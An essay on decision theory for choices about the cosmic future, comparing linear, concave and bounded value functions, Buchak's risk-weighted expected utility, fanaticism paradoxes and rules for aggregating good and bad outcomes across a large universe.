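# Risk aversion and the aggregation of values in choices about the cosmic future

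## A sure share or a gamble on everything: the terms of the choice

Some decisions may settle how people, or whatever succeeds them, use most of the universe they can reach. Writers on the long-term future disagree about how to make such decisions under uncertainty. One could secure a partial success, such as guaranteeing that a fixed fraction of the reachable galaxies goes to good ends, or try for complete success at the risk of complete failure. Which is better depends on how value grows with resources and on what attitude to risk is reasonable. The question gets harder when the decision has to serve many people, rival groups, or one person who isn't sure which moral view is right.

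In its simplest form, the choice is between a sure share and a gamble on everything. With the sure share, half of the reachable universe (the galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle settle and use) goes to good use by the chooser's own standard, and the other half comes to nothing. With the gamble, which cannot be repeated, a fair coin decides whether all of the reachable universe goes to good use or none of it does. Any part that does not go to good use is empty rather than terrible, and has zero value.

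Choices this simple may never arise, but approximate versions could. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers a case in which the first actor to build a machine far more capable than any human gains a large enough lead to determine the whole future alone.

### How much there is to divide

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe we could ever reach. Because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, a light signal that leaves Earth today can never reach anything that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those astronomers can observe, and that they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. His calculation gives 17.5 billion galaxies, but he rounds up because galaxy counts are so uncertain. Spacecraft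 would be slower than light, and since volume grows with the cube of distance, ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could. These limits assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that they may not hold if the expansion does not keep accelerating.

Other estimates are similar to Ord's or lower. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars that Earth's radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, which is within Ord's range. Bostrom and colleagues give 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, a thousand times fewer than Ord at both ends of the range. They estimate that these stars could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe, or at least 10⁵⁸ human minds running on computers.

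Numbers like these come from simple arithmetic on speculative inputs. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made an earlier calculation for the Virgo Supercluster alone, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that ten billion people could live around each of its 10¹³ stars, which gives 10²³ people alive at once. For simulated people, he divided the computing power that engineers might one day draw from a star (10⁴² operations per second) by the amount needed to simulate one brain (10¹⁷), which works out to about 10³⁸ lives per century across the supercluster. Bostrom says the exact figures don't matter for his argument, only that they are huge.

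It is less obvious whether the size of the reachable universe matters for the choice between a sure share and a gamble. Ord notes that about three galaxies slip out of reach every year, which is only one part in five billion of the total. He argues that a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in five billion. That trade makes sense if a chooser values a small chance of the whole universe as much as an equally small share of it, as some choosers do, but others value the two very differently.

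### Four ways of valuing a share

Let x be the share of the reachable universe that goes to good use, from 0 to 1. A value function v measures how good each share is. By convention, v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. Stretching or shifting the scale would not change how any single chooser ranks her options.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, has the same structure. On this theory, a rational chooser takes the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities, where utility stands for how much she cares about each outcome. If she cares about outcomes exactly in proportion to how good they are, v can serve as her utility function.

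Both options here have the same expected amount of resources, half the universe, so the choice between them depends on the shape of v. If v is concave, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Jensen's inequality then implies that the expected value of a gamble cannot exceed the value of its average outcome. The table compares the options for four shapes of v. The fourth column gives the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed share that the chooser values as much as the coin flip. The last column gives the probability of winning at which the chooser would value a gamble on everything as much as a guaranteed half.

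| Value of a share x | Guaranteed half | Even chance of everything | Certainty equivalent of the coin-flip | Chance needed to match a guaranteed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| √x | 0.71 | 0.50 | 25% | 71% |
| Rises evenly to 1 at a 1% share, then flat | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 100% |
| x² | 0.25 | 0.50 | 71% | 25% |

On the linear view, twice the resources are twice as good, so a guaranteed half is exactly as good as a 50% chance of everything, and a 51% chance would be better. Bostrom assumes roughly this view when he supposes that one person's welfare counts for no less because many other happy people exist, so that twice as many galaxies filled with equally good lives would have twice the value.

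A chooser with the square-root function clearly prefers the sure share. She would accept a guaranteed quarter of the universe, about five billion galaxies by Ord's count, in place of the coin-flip, and she would want at least a 71% chance of total success before giving up a guaranteed half.

The function that flattens out at 1% is the simplest kind of bounded view, one on which value has a ceiling. Someone who holds it would give up the coin-flip for any guaranteed share above half of one percent, and would never trade a guaranteed half for a gamble that might fail. The absolute size of the universe also matters to her choice, because the ceiling presumably sits at a quantity of resources, here 200 million galaxies, rather than at a percentage. If slow ships cut the reachable universe to a thousandth of Ord's figure, the total would be 20 million galaxies. That is far below her ceiling, so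 she would value every share in proportion to its size and be indifferent between the guaranteed half and the coin-flip. A thousandfold disagreement about how far ships can travel could therefore decide her choice, though someone with the linear view can ignore it here.

With x², the gamble is the better choice. This view is unusual but not absurd. It might suit someone who cares about a single project spanning all the galaxies and thinks half the project is worth much less than half as much as the whole.

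Most people's values probably mix these shapes. Bostrom allows for one component, such as diversity, that extra population adds to more and more slowly, and another that grows in proportion to the number of lives. At exactly even odds, the gamble and a sure half share are equally good on the second component, so any concave component, however small, makes the sure share better overall. At 60% odds, the gamble is better on the second component, so the choice depends on the relative sizes of the two.

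### The same quarter by another route

In a small-scale version of the choice, Bostrom and colleagues say that most people would much rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. They take this to suggest that power has fairly rapidly diminishing utility for the typical person. They may well be right, but the preference alone doesn't establish it, because someone who gave equal weight to each life under her control could make the same choice simply out of dislike for the 90% risk of having no power.

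The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, separates the two motives with a pair of characters who both prefer $50 to a coin-flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather have the guarantee than risk ending up with nothing. An example in Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) isolates Bob's attitude by using pleasure instead of money. A birdwatcher gets the same extra pleasure from every new species she sees. She is certain to see 10 on one trip, while another offers a 60% chance of 20 and a 40% chance of none. The risky trip has the higher expectation, 12 species, but many people would take the safe one without seeming unreasonable.

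Expected utility theory has no separate place for Bob's reason, so Buchak proposes a different rule, risk-weighted expected utility. List the outcomes of a gamble from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. Let u be the utility of each and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The formula starts with the gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a risk function r of the probability of doing at least that well. The function never falls as the probability rises, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as r(p) = p² is, uncertain improvements get less weight than their probabilities, which makes the chooser cautious. At the extreme, r is zero for anything short of certainty, and the chooser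 considers only the worst case. Buchak's theory is still being actively developed. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes its central feature as attention to the probability of doing strictly better than an outcome, as well as the probability of the outcome itself.

In the cosmic choice, someone with the linear view and r(p) = p² values the guaranteed half at 0.5. The gamble's worst outcome is worth 0, and the improvement to 1 has a probability of 0.5, so the gamble is worth 0 + (0.5)² × 1 = 0.25 to her. Her certainty equivalent is a quarter of the universe, the same as for the person with square-root value who follows ordinary expected utility.

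The two choosers value all-or-nothing gambles identically at every probability, not just at even odds. If a gamble wins everything with probability p, the square-root chooser is indifferent between it and a sure share c when √c = p, so c = p². The linear chooser with the squared risk function is also indifferent at p². You therefore can't tell the two apart by offering them all-or-nothing gambles on the universe.

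To tell the two choosers apart, we have to improve the gamble's worst outcome. Suppose the coin flip now gives a quarter of the universe on tails and all of it on heads. With square-root value, the flip is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which is more than the 0.71 of a guaranteed half, so that chooser gambles. With linear value and the squared risk function, it is worth 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.44, which is less than 0.5, so that chooser takes the guaranteed half. The square-root chooser is mainly afraid of having very little, and she already considers a quarter of the universe a lot. The linear chooser dislikes the spread between outcomes, and much of that spread remains.

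The difference between the two attitudes matters because different arguments bear on each. A concave value function is a claim about what is good, and it would hold even without uncertainty. Someone could dispute it by pointing out that the people in the last galaxy would be no less happy than the people in the first. Buchak treats the risk function, which makes no claim about how good anything is, as the chooser's way of structuring her aims, distinct from her beliefs and desires. She thinks rationality leaves it up to the chooser, within limits.

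Some decision theorists would resist the distinction. Buchak describes a common position, constructivism, on which a utility function only summarises someone's preferences. It is whatever quantity she acts as if she were maximising on average. For a constructivist who sees only the choice of a guaranteed half, there is no fact yet about whether the chooser resembles Alice or Bob, though more choices can supply one. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if someone turns down a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, and concave utility is the whole explanation, then she must also turn down a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet however large the gain. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes the theorem as strong evidence that concave utility can't fully account for plausible levels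 of caution. Much of people's everyday prudence may therefore have nothing to do with diminishing value, which makes it risky to infer the value of galaxies from it.

"Risk aversion" can also refer to a third attitude, the wish to be confident that one's own choice made things better, however good or bad the rest of the universe turns out to be.

### Whether caution about value itself is rational

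Few decision theorists object to concave value functions, but many philosophers and economists think that caution about value itself is irrational, usually because it violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a lottery that yields A with some probability and C otherwise to one that yields B with the same probability and C otherwise, whatever C may be. The statistician Leonard Savage's version, the sure-thing principle, concerns states of the world: if two options have the same result in some state, that result should not affect which option you choose. The argument is that only one state will turn out to be real, and what you would have received in another state can't make your actual prize any better or worse.

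In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which most people turned out to break the rule. In Buchak's version, the first choice is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, and most people take the chance at $5 million. The second is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Here most people take the certain million. Yet the two choices differ only in a part that both options share, which is an 89% chance of nothing in the first choice and an 89% chance of $1 million in the second.

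No assignment of utilities fits both choices. With the utility of $0 set to zero, choosing the 10% chance of $5 million requires 0.10 × u($5m) to exceed 0.11 × u($1m), while choosing the certain million requires the reverse. Buchak's formula can fit both. If r(p) = p², the utility of money is its square root, and $1 million counts as one unit, then the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.022 and the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.012. In the other problem, the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.992.

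The fact that most people choose this way doesn't make it rational. Arif Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, remarks that the mismatch between Savage's theory and people's practice may be irrelevant to a theory of how they ought to choose. Defenders of independence can also ask what happens if the 89% event is settled first and doesn't occur. Both problems then leave the same choice, between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. A person with the Allais preferences must either abandon one of her two plans or let a prize that is no longer on offer influence her.

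Buchak replies that expected utility theory leaves out a part of practical reasoning. An agent must judge how much she values each outcome and how likely it is, but she must also decide how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better. Orthodox theorists let her value outcomes as she likes but allow only one way to trade guarantees against chances, which is to average the values of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

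Buchak locates the dispute in an axiom she calls Unrestricted Tradeoff Consistency. Roughly, if two improvements compensate for the same loss in one gamble, they must do so in every gamble. In her counterexample, an agent betting on a coin would accept $150 instead of $170 on tails in return for $10 more on heads, whether heads rises from $0 to $10 or from $100 to $110. She would also accept $50 instead of $70 on tails if heads rises from $0 to $10. The axiom then requires her to accept that same drop on tails if heads rises from $100 to $110, but she refuses. Every trade she accepts moves money from the better outcome to the worse one, while the trade she refuses does the reverse. An agent with linear value and r(½) = ⅓ has exactly these preferences. Buchak compares her to someone who thinks it fair to take $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off, but not the reverse. On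 this reading, the agent values money consistently, but its importance in the gamble depends on whether it falls in the better or the worse outcome.

The orthodox theory can accommodate Bob's caution if the probabilities stay as the weights and the caution goes into the utilities. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) calls this the redescription strategy. In the cosmic gamble, Buchak's formula multiplies the value of winning by 0.25. One can read that as a weight of 0.25 on a prize worth 1 or, with the same result, as the true probability of 0.5 on a prize worth only 0.5, because the chooser won it in a gamble that could have left her with nothing. The drawback is that an outcome now includes the gamble it came from, which allows so much freedom in assigning utilities that almost any pattern of choice counts as maximising the expectation of something.

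Neither side has a conclusive argument. Buchak concludes, fairly modestly, that once it is clear what cautious choosers are doing, defenders of the orthodox theory must show why everyone has to average. One popular defence is that averaging gives better results over a long run of gambles, but this is weak for a decision about the whole reachable universe, which happens once. The argument from settling the 89% event first is stronger because it doesn't depend on repetition, though it applies only if the decision unfolds in stages.

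### Whose values go into the sum

The discussion so far has assumed one chooser applying one standard. Real decisions on this scale would have to combine several standards. Writers call such combining "aggregation", but what they combine varies considerably.

Often they mean people's interests. Even if each person gains less and less from extra resources, total welfare can grow in proportion to them, provided that the extra galaxies go to extra people. Bostrom observes that material resources do less and less for an individual once she has met her basic needs, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of much more modest means. (He adds that future technology might change this by turning resources into longer lives and greater mental powers.) If each person's welfare grows only with the square root of her resources, four times the resources make one person twice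 as well off. Spread over four times as many people, they produce four times the welfare. A well-known theorem by the economist John Harsanyi addresses how to carry such sums over to risky choices.

In other cases, the values to combine are the goals of rival groups. Bostrom and colleagues mention states, firms and political parties with different ideas about how to organise society. If one group loses the coin toss and gets nothing, another may get everything, so the universe isn't necessarily left empty. Groups can also bargain, threaten and break promises, which a value function doesn't represent.

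The competing standards may also belong to one person who is uncertain about morality. She might be half convinced of the linear view and half convinced of the square-root view. The weights are then her own degrees of belief, and there is no bargaining. It's a further question whether she should treat uncertainty about what is valuable in the same way as uncertainty about how a coin will land.

Scoring the whole universe as 1 was a harmless convention before, but in each of these cases it can affect the choice. Suppose the half-convinced person is offered a guaranteed half of the universe or a 51% chance of all of it. The gamble scores higher on the linear view, 0.51 to 0.50, but the guarantee scores higher on the square-root view, 0.71 to 0.51. If the scores are added with equal weights, the guarantee wins by 1.21 to 1.02. But if the whole universe matters a hundred times more on the linear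 view than on the square-root view, the linear scores become 51 and 50, and the gamble wins by 51.51 to 50.71.

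## A guaranteed solar-system utopia or a tiny chance of the best future

On the linear view, a guaranteed half of the universe is exactly as good as a fair coin flip between all of it and nothing, so even slight concavity favors the guarantee. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a choice with far more extreme numbers. One option guarantees a very good society that never leaves the solar system. The other gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of a future close to the best humanity could achieve, and otherwise leads to human extinction. Few people would be tempted by the second option, but on the linear view it is far better.

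The guaranteed option is a society that most people would be delighted to get, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science keeps advancing safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

### A scale built from gambles

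Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how good this society is on a scale where extinction has a value of 0 and a "best feasible future" has a value of 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over how things might go. They call a future mostly great if its value is above 0.5, and near-best (or a "eutopia") if it is above 0.9.

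A future has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A future is therefore mostly great if one should prefer it to a coin-flip between the best feasible future and extinction, which is worth 0.5. If common-sense utopia isn't mostly great, we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction rather than common-sense utopia. Eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so that gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

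The scale relies on expected utility theory, including the independence axiom, so it can't represent the preferences of Buchak's cautious chooser. Anyone who used it to measure her values would mistake her dislike of risk for a high opinion of the safe future. The same caveat applies to every intuition about gambles in the rest of this debate.

### The linear verdict

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same figure as Ord, 20 billion reachable galaxies. On the linear view, an ideal society that filled the whole Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹, assuming that nobody else would have put the other galaxies to very good use. The gamble is worth 0.00001 if its prize has a value of 1, and 0.000009 if the prize only just counts as near-best. That makes the gamble 180,000 to 200,000 times as valuable as the Milky Way utopia.

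The guaranteed society is much smaller than that, with one star out of roughly 10²². Its value is therefore about 10⁻²² of the best future's, and the gamble is better by a factor of around 10¹⁷. This estimate is generous to the society because it assumes that it uses its star as well as the best future would use each of its own. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the very best uses of resources probably produce far more value per unit than almost any others, so a merely happy and free society would be worth even less.

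The kinds of caution that were decisive in the choice between a guaranteed half and a coin flip don't help much here. In the table, the gamble's prize is the whole reachable universe, with a value of 1, and the utopia is one star out of 10²².

| How the chooser values outcomes | Guaranteed utopia | 0.001% chance of everything | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²² | 10⁻⁵ | Gamble |
| Linear, with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² | 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁰ | Gamble |
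| Square root | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁵ | Gamble |
| Fifth root | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | Utopia |
| Bounded, with half the ceiling reached at one star | 0.5 | 10⁻⁵ | Utopia |

The square-root chooser, who would accept a guaranteed quarter of the universe in place of a coin-flip for all of it, takes the one-in-100,000 gamble. Only someone for whom extra resources lose value very quickly would refuse. The fifth-root chooser does refuse, but she would accept if the chance rose to one in 10,000, and she would accept at any fixed odds if the prize were large enough. Partly for this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, and focus on views on which value has an upper limit.

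Someone could accept the linear ranking and still decline to gamble. The linear view only says which prospects are better, so it can be combined with a moral rule against taking such risks, as a footnote in the edition published by Forethought, MacAskill's research organisation, points out. The paper's objection is that the ranking itself is wrong to value a tiny chance of a grand future vastly more than a certain utopia, whether or not anyone would take the gamble.

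### The case for a ceiling

Philosophers call the linear view "fanatical" because of verdicts like this one. A view is fanatical if, for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, there is some prize large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the guarantee. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) describes a more disturbing version in which the losing outcome is terrible instead of empty. Under total utilitarianism, a guaranteed billion galaxies of bliss is worse than a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering, provided the remaining 0.00001% brings something good enough.

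On a bounded view, no future can be worth more than some maximum, say 1. A probability p of any prize is then worth at most p, so a guaranteed good worth more than p is better than the gamble, however large the prize.

A ceiling on value also deals with the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The prize is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A chooser with linear values would give up any finite good for one ticket, and whatever prize she won, she would rather hand it back and play again. With a ceiling on value, the sum is finite, so the ticket is worth only a finite amount. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen also points out that the most natural extension of the axioms of expected utility theory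 to gambles with infinitely many outcomes requires utility to be bounded.

In an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, MacAskill says his discomfort isn't only about tiny probabilities. Suppose the alternative to the solar-system utopia is a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size, with extinction otherwise. The gamble is worth twice as much as the guarantee on the linear view, but he still finds choosing it problematic. He is no happier with the alternatives, though, and describes the whole area as "a mess".

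### What it costs to refuse

He is pessimistic partly because philosophers have shown that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept other things that look nearly as bad. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas give a simple version of the problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). In their example, you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts your chance by only a tenth of one percent, so each one seems an excellent trade. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹.

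If every swap is an improvement and betterness is transitive (A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C), then the last ticket is better than the first. There are three ways to respond. You can accept the conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call being reckless. You can deny that every swap is an improvement, which they call being timid. Or you can give up transitivity.

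Someone with a bounded view has to be timid. For the last chooser in the table, the value function can be x/(1 + x), where x is the amount of good in the future, measured in solar-system utopias. This function is 0.5 at one utopia and approaches 1 as x grows. She would refuse to exchange a 99% chance of 10,000 utopias for a 98.9% chance of 10²² utopias, a billion billion times as many, because the first is worth 0.9899 to her and the second only 0.989.

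The devil's chain is less of a problem for someone who only wants to refuse the 0.001% gamble. Getting from one star to 10²² takes only 22 tenfold increases, and a person who accepted the devil's terms at every step would still have a 97.8% chance of the whole reachable universe. To end up at 0.001% in the same number of steps, she would have to give up about 41% of her remaining chance each time. Many people would refuse the first such trade, a 59% chance of ten utopias in place of one for certain, and would not seem timid for doing so. The paradox has its full force only when prizes can grow without limit, beyond what the reachable universe could hold.

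Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) concludes that accepting fanaticism is the lesser evil. Wilkinson also uses a chain of trades like the devil's, and adds arguments that don't need one.

It seems that multiplying every prize in a choice by the same number shouldn't change which option is better. But a chooser who values x utopias at x/(1 + x) prefers one guaranteed utopia (expected value 0.5) to a 10% chance of a thousand (0.0999). If both prizes are a thousand times smaller, she prefers the gamble, because a guaranteed thousandth of a utopia is worth 0.001 to her and a 10% chance of one utopia is worth 0.05. Wilkinson argues that someone who denies fanaticism can avoid such inconsistency only by being absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. On this view, she would accept a gamble at one probability if the prize were large enough, but at a very slightly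 lower probability she would refuse it however large the prize.

Another argument, known as the Egyptology objection, is that if the ceiling applies to all the value there ever is, what happened in ancient Egypt can affect what we ought to do now. Suppose the choice is again between one guaranteed utopia and a 10% chance of a thousand. If nothing else of value has ever existed, our chooser takes the guarantee. If history already contains 99 utopias' worth of good, the guarantee raises the total value from 0.99 to 0.9901, while the gamble raises it to an expected 0.9909, so she gambles. She would need to know how much good the past contained before deciding about the future, even though nothing she does can affect the past.

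She could avoid this by ignoring Egypt and applying the ceiling only to the good that her own choice, or humanity's, adds. Wilkinson replies with the Indology objection, named after the study of ancient India. Suppose she prefers the safe option however much value the rest of the universe turns out to contain. If she is uncertain about that value in the right way, the risky option can give her at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some of them. She must then either deny that the risky option is better, which is very hard to do, or choose it while knowing that she would wish she had played safe whatever she learned about the rest of the universe.

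Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a closely related objection to views that cap only the value of the difference humanity makes. They discuss such views anyway because views that cap the total value of everything, though more natural, would in practice be almost equivalent to the linear view if the universe is as large as cosmologists suspect.

### How low the ceiling would have to be

A ceiling on value supports choosing the guaranteed utopia only if the ceiling is low. In the symposium, Mogensen asked why it matters whether value is linear in resources, since value could level off and still leave room for futures many orders of magnitude better than the present. MacAskill agreed that this was possible in principle, but he thought that anyone who believes in a ceiling does so because of a common-sense intuition, which also implies that the ceiling is very low on a cosmic scale. He thinks a solar-system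 utopia lasting until the Sun dies, in about five billion years, would get us more than 50% of the way to the upper bound.

His examples don't support a claim that strong. Refusing a one-in-10²² chance of the best future shows only that the utopia is worth more than 10⁻²² on the scale. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) reports a stronger intuition, that no future could be good enough to justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of reaching it. This puts the utopia above 0.001. Putting it above 0.5 means preferring it to an even chance of the best possible future, and someone might well refuse the long odds but hesitate over the even chance. People may also be reacting to the risk or to the word "extinction" instead of judging how good the larger future would be.

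Several participants in Tremlett's symposium objected to the low ceiling or offered other explanations for its appeal. The philosopher Tyler John asked what MacAskill would say if no gamble were involved. MacAskill replied that one can believe a huge amount is at stake in the future without believing that value is proportional to the number of happy people. John granted that such views are possible, but he thought it would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars" that having 10¹² people is great and having more is no better. MacAskill is right, but his reply doesn't explain why value should stop increasing where it does.

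Seth Herd, another participant, argued that what is good for everyone must be the sum of what is good for each person. If the sum isn't linear, he asked, who is worth less than the others? A defender of the ceiling can answer that nobody is, because the function applies to the total, and adding or removing any one of a trillion equally happy people changes the value by the same amount. The harder part of his question remains, because each of those people changes the value far less than she would in a smaller population, though her life is just as good for her.

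Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, worried that such views lead to egoism. He didn't spell out the argument, but it can be reconstructed. If each extra being matters less when more beings matter, then helping someone does the most good in scenarios where very few beings matter. A person who isn't sure who matters will therefore give extra weight to those scenarios, where the beings who matter are the ones she is surest of, such as herself.

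Lukas Gloor was more sympathetic to the utopia, but for a different reason. It secures a future for people who already exist, many of whom have goals that need few resources, and he didn't want other considerations to swamp their interests entirely. Someone who agrees with him can refuse the gamble without believing that the value of happy lives levels off.

The researcher David Manheim asked whether a future full of near-identical lives might be less valuable than one full of different lives, which would give a principled reason for value to have a limit. MacAskill has since developed an idea of this kind in *The Saturation View*. Each experience adds value to its own region of the space of possible experiences, and near-duplicates add less and less. Total value is limited because there are only so many kinds of experience. This limit is better motivated than one based on the number of people,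 but it is probably high. By default, each experience covers only a tiny part of the space, and value grows roughly in proportion to the number of experiences until a great many are similar. A hundred billion people around one star might fill very little of the space, in which case the 0.001% gamble could look attractive again.

### Combining the good with the bad

The futures considered so far have been either good or empty. A civilisation spread over billions of galaxies would presumably contain some suffering, so a bounded view needs a rule for combining good and bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two rules. Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of good offsets one unit of bad at small scales. Let v be a function that levels off.

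Separate aggregation applies the function v to the good and the bad separately and then adds the results, giving v(g) + v(−b). Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the function, giving v(g − b).

In their example, one future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. The earlier function, extended to negative amounts as x/(1 + |x|), gives the second future a value of 0.83 under either rule. The first is worth 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41 under separate aggregation and 0.9 under joint aggregation, so it is better than the second only under joint aggregation.

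At cosmic scale the disagreement becomes extreme. Suppose that a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars and uses them superbly, except that one part in 10²² of its resources goes to something bad. That is one star system's worth. If a single star system of good gets at least halfway to the ceiling, and the view treats good and bad symmetrically, then a single star system of bad gets at least halfway to the floor. The civilisation has almost the maximum of good, close to 1, minus at least 0.5 for the bad, so it falls short of being mostly great. As a share of today's global wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, one part in 10²² is about four millionths of a cent. (The essay's footnote says less than a ten-millionth of a cent, apparently a slip for a dollar.)

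The fraction is a little misleading because the loss depends on the absolute quantity of bad, so a civilisation with only a million stars would lose just as much value from one bad star system. Still, the example shows that a low ceiling makes a great future almost impossible to reach once any suffering is present, even though it seemed to make one easy to reach. If bad things count for more than good ones, as many people think, even less suffering would be enough to rule out a great future. A higher ceiling would help, but it would also bring back something close to the linear view and its gambles.

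Under joint aggregation, the same civilisation has a net total of almost 10²² units and a value of nearly 1. It could contain a good deal of suffering and still be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this rule makes great futures easy to reach. They reject it mainly because of what happens when good and bad nearly balance. A future with a million galaxies of good and exactly enough bad to cancel it has a value of 0, the same as extinction. Adding one solar-system utopia raises the net total from 0 to 1, and the value of the whole future from 0 to at least 0.5. It seems absurd that one good star system, among millions of galaxies half full of misery, could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

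Their other objection concerns very bad futures and applies whether or not value has a floor as well as a ceiling. Suppose there is a floor and the world already contains a thousand star systems of net suffering, with a value of −0.999. A chooser who aggregates jointly would accept a coin flip between cancelling all of it and increasing it to 10²⁰ star systems, because the flip has an expected value of about −0.5. Separate aggregation with a floor has a similar defect. Once there is enough suffering, adding a practically unlimited amount more barely lowers the total value, so a tiny extra good can outweigh it.

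If value has a ceiling but no floor, very bad futures dominate the calculation. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks the reader to imagine a solar system devoted to long lives of excruciating suffering. Making it ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, which suggests that value has no floor. A universe of such solar systems would then be at least 10²² times as bad as a solar-system utopia near the ceiling is good. Anyone who gives that outcome a probability of more than about one in 10²² must conclude that humanity's survival has negative expected value, unless aliens who would do worse are likely to settle our part of the universe if we don't. Someone who adopted a ceiling to avoid risking extinction for a tiny chance of the best future would then prefer extinction in order to avoid a far smaller chance of a universe of suffering.

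## How a large universe changes the choice

In the Egyptology example, 99 utopias' worth of past good was enough to change a chooser's mind about a gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the real amount is probably far larger. According to leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of a whole that may be infinite, so a vast number of other civilisations very likely exist. Nobody on Earth can affect most of them, but anyone who cares how good the universe is as a whole must include their value in every option. This background value can change how a cautious person chooses between a guaranteed half of the reachable universe and a coin-flip for all of it.

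### A background of known size

Let B be the background value, measured in reachable universes put to good use. With square-root value, a share x now brings the total to √(B + x). The chooser's certainty equivalent c for the coin-flip satisfies

√(B + c) = ½√B + ½√(B + 1)

and squaring both sides gives

c = ¼ + ½[√(B(B + 1)) − B]

With no background, c is 25%, as before. It rises to 46% when B is 1 and to 49.4% when B is 10. For large B, c is close to ½ − 1/(16B).

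Her value function is the same, but she now weighs gains and losses nearly in proportion to their size, because the square-root curve bends sharply near zero and is almost straight over a short stretch far along it. A standard approximation in economics gives the same result. It puts the certainty equivalent below the gamble's average by about half the gamble's variance times the curvature, −v″/v′. The coin-flip has a variance of ¼ and the square root has a curvature of 1/(2B) at B, so the shortfall is 1/(16B). With a background of six reachable universes, she would give up a guaranteed half for a 51% chance of everything, whereas with no background she wanted a 71% chance.

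The effect is larger when the ceiling is low. The chooser who valued x solar-system utopias at x/(1 + x) preferred one guaranteed utopia to a 0.001% chance of the whole reachable universe. She would switch to the gamble if about 100,000 such utopias already existed elsewhere, a tiny fraction of the number of stars in one galaxy. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes almost no practical difference.

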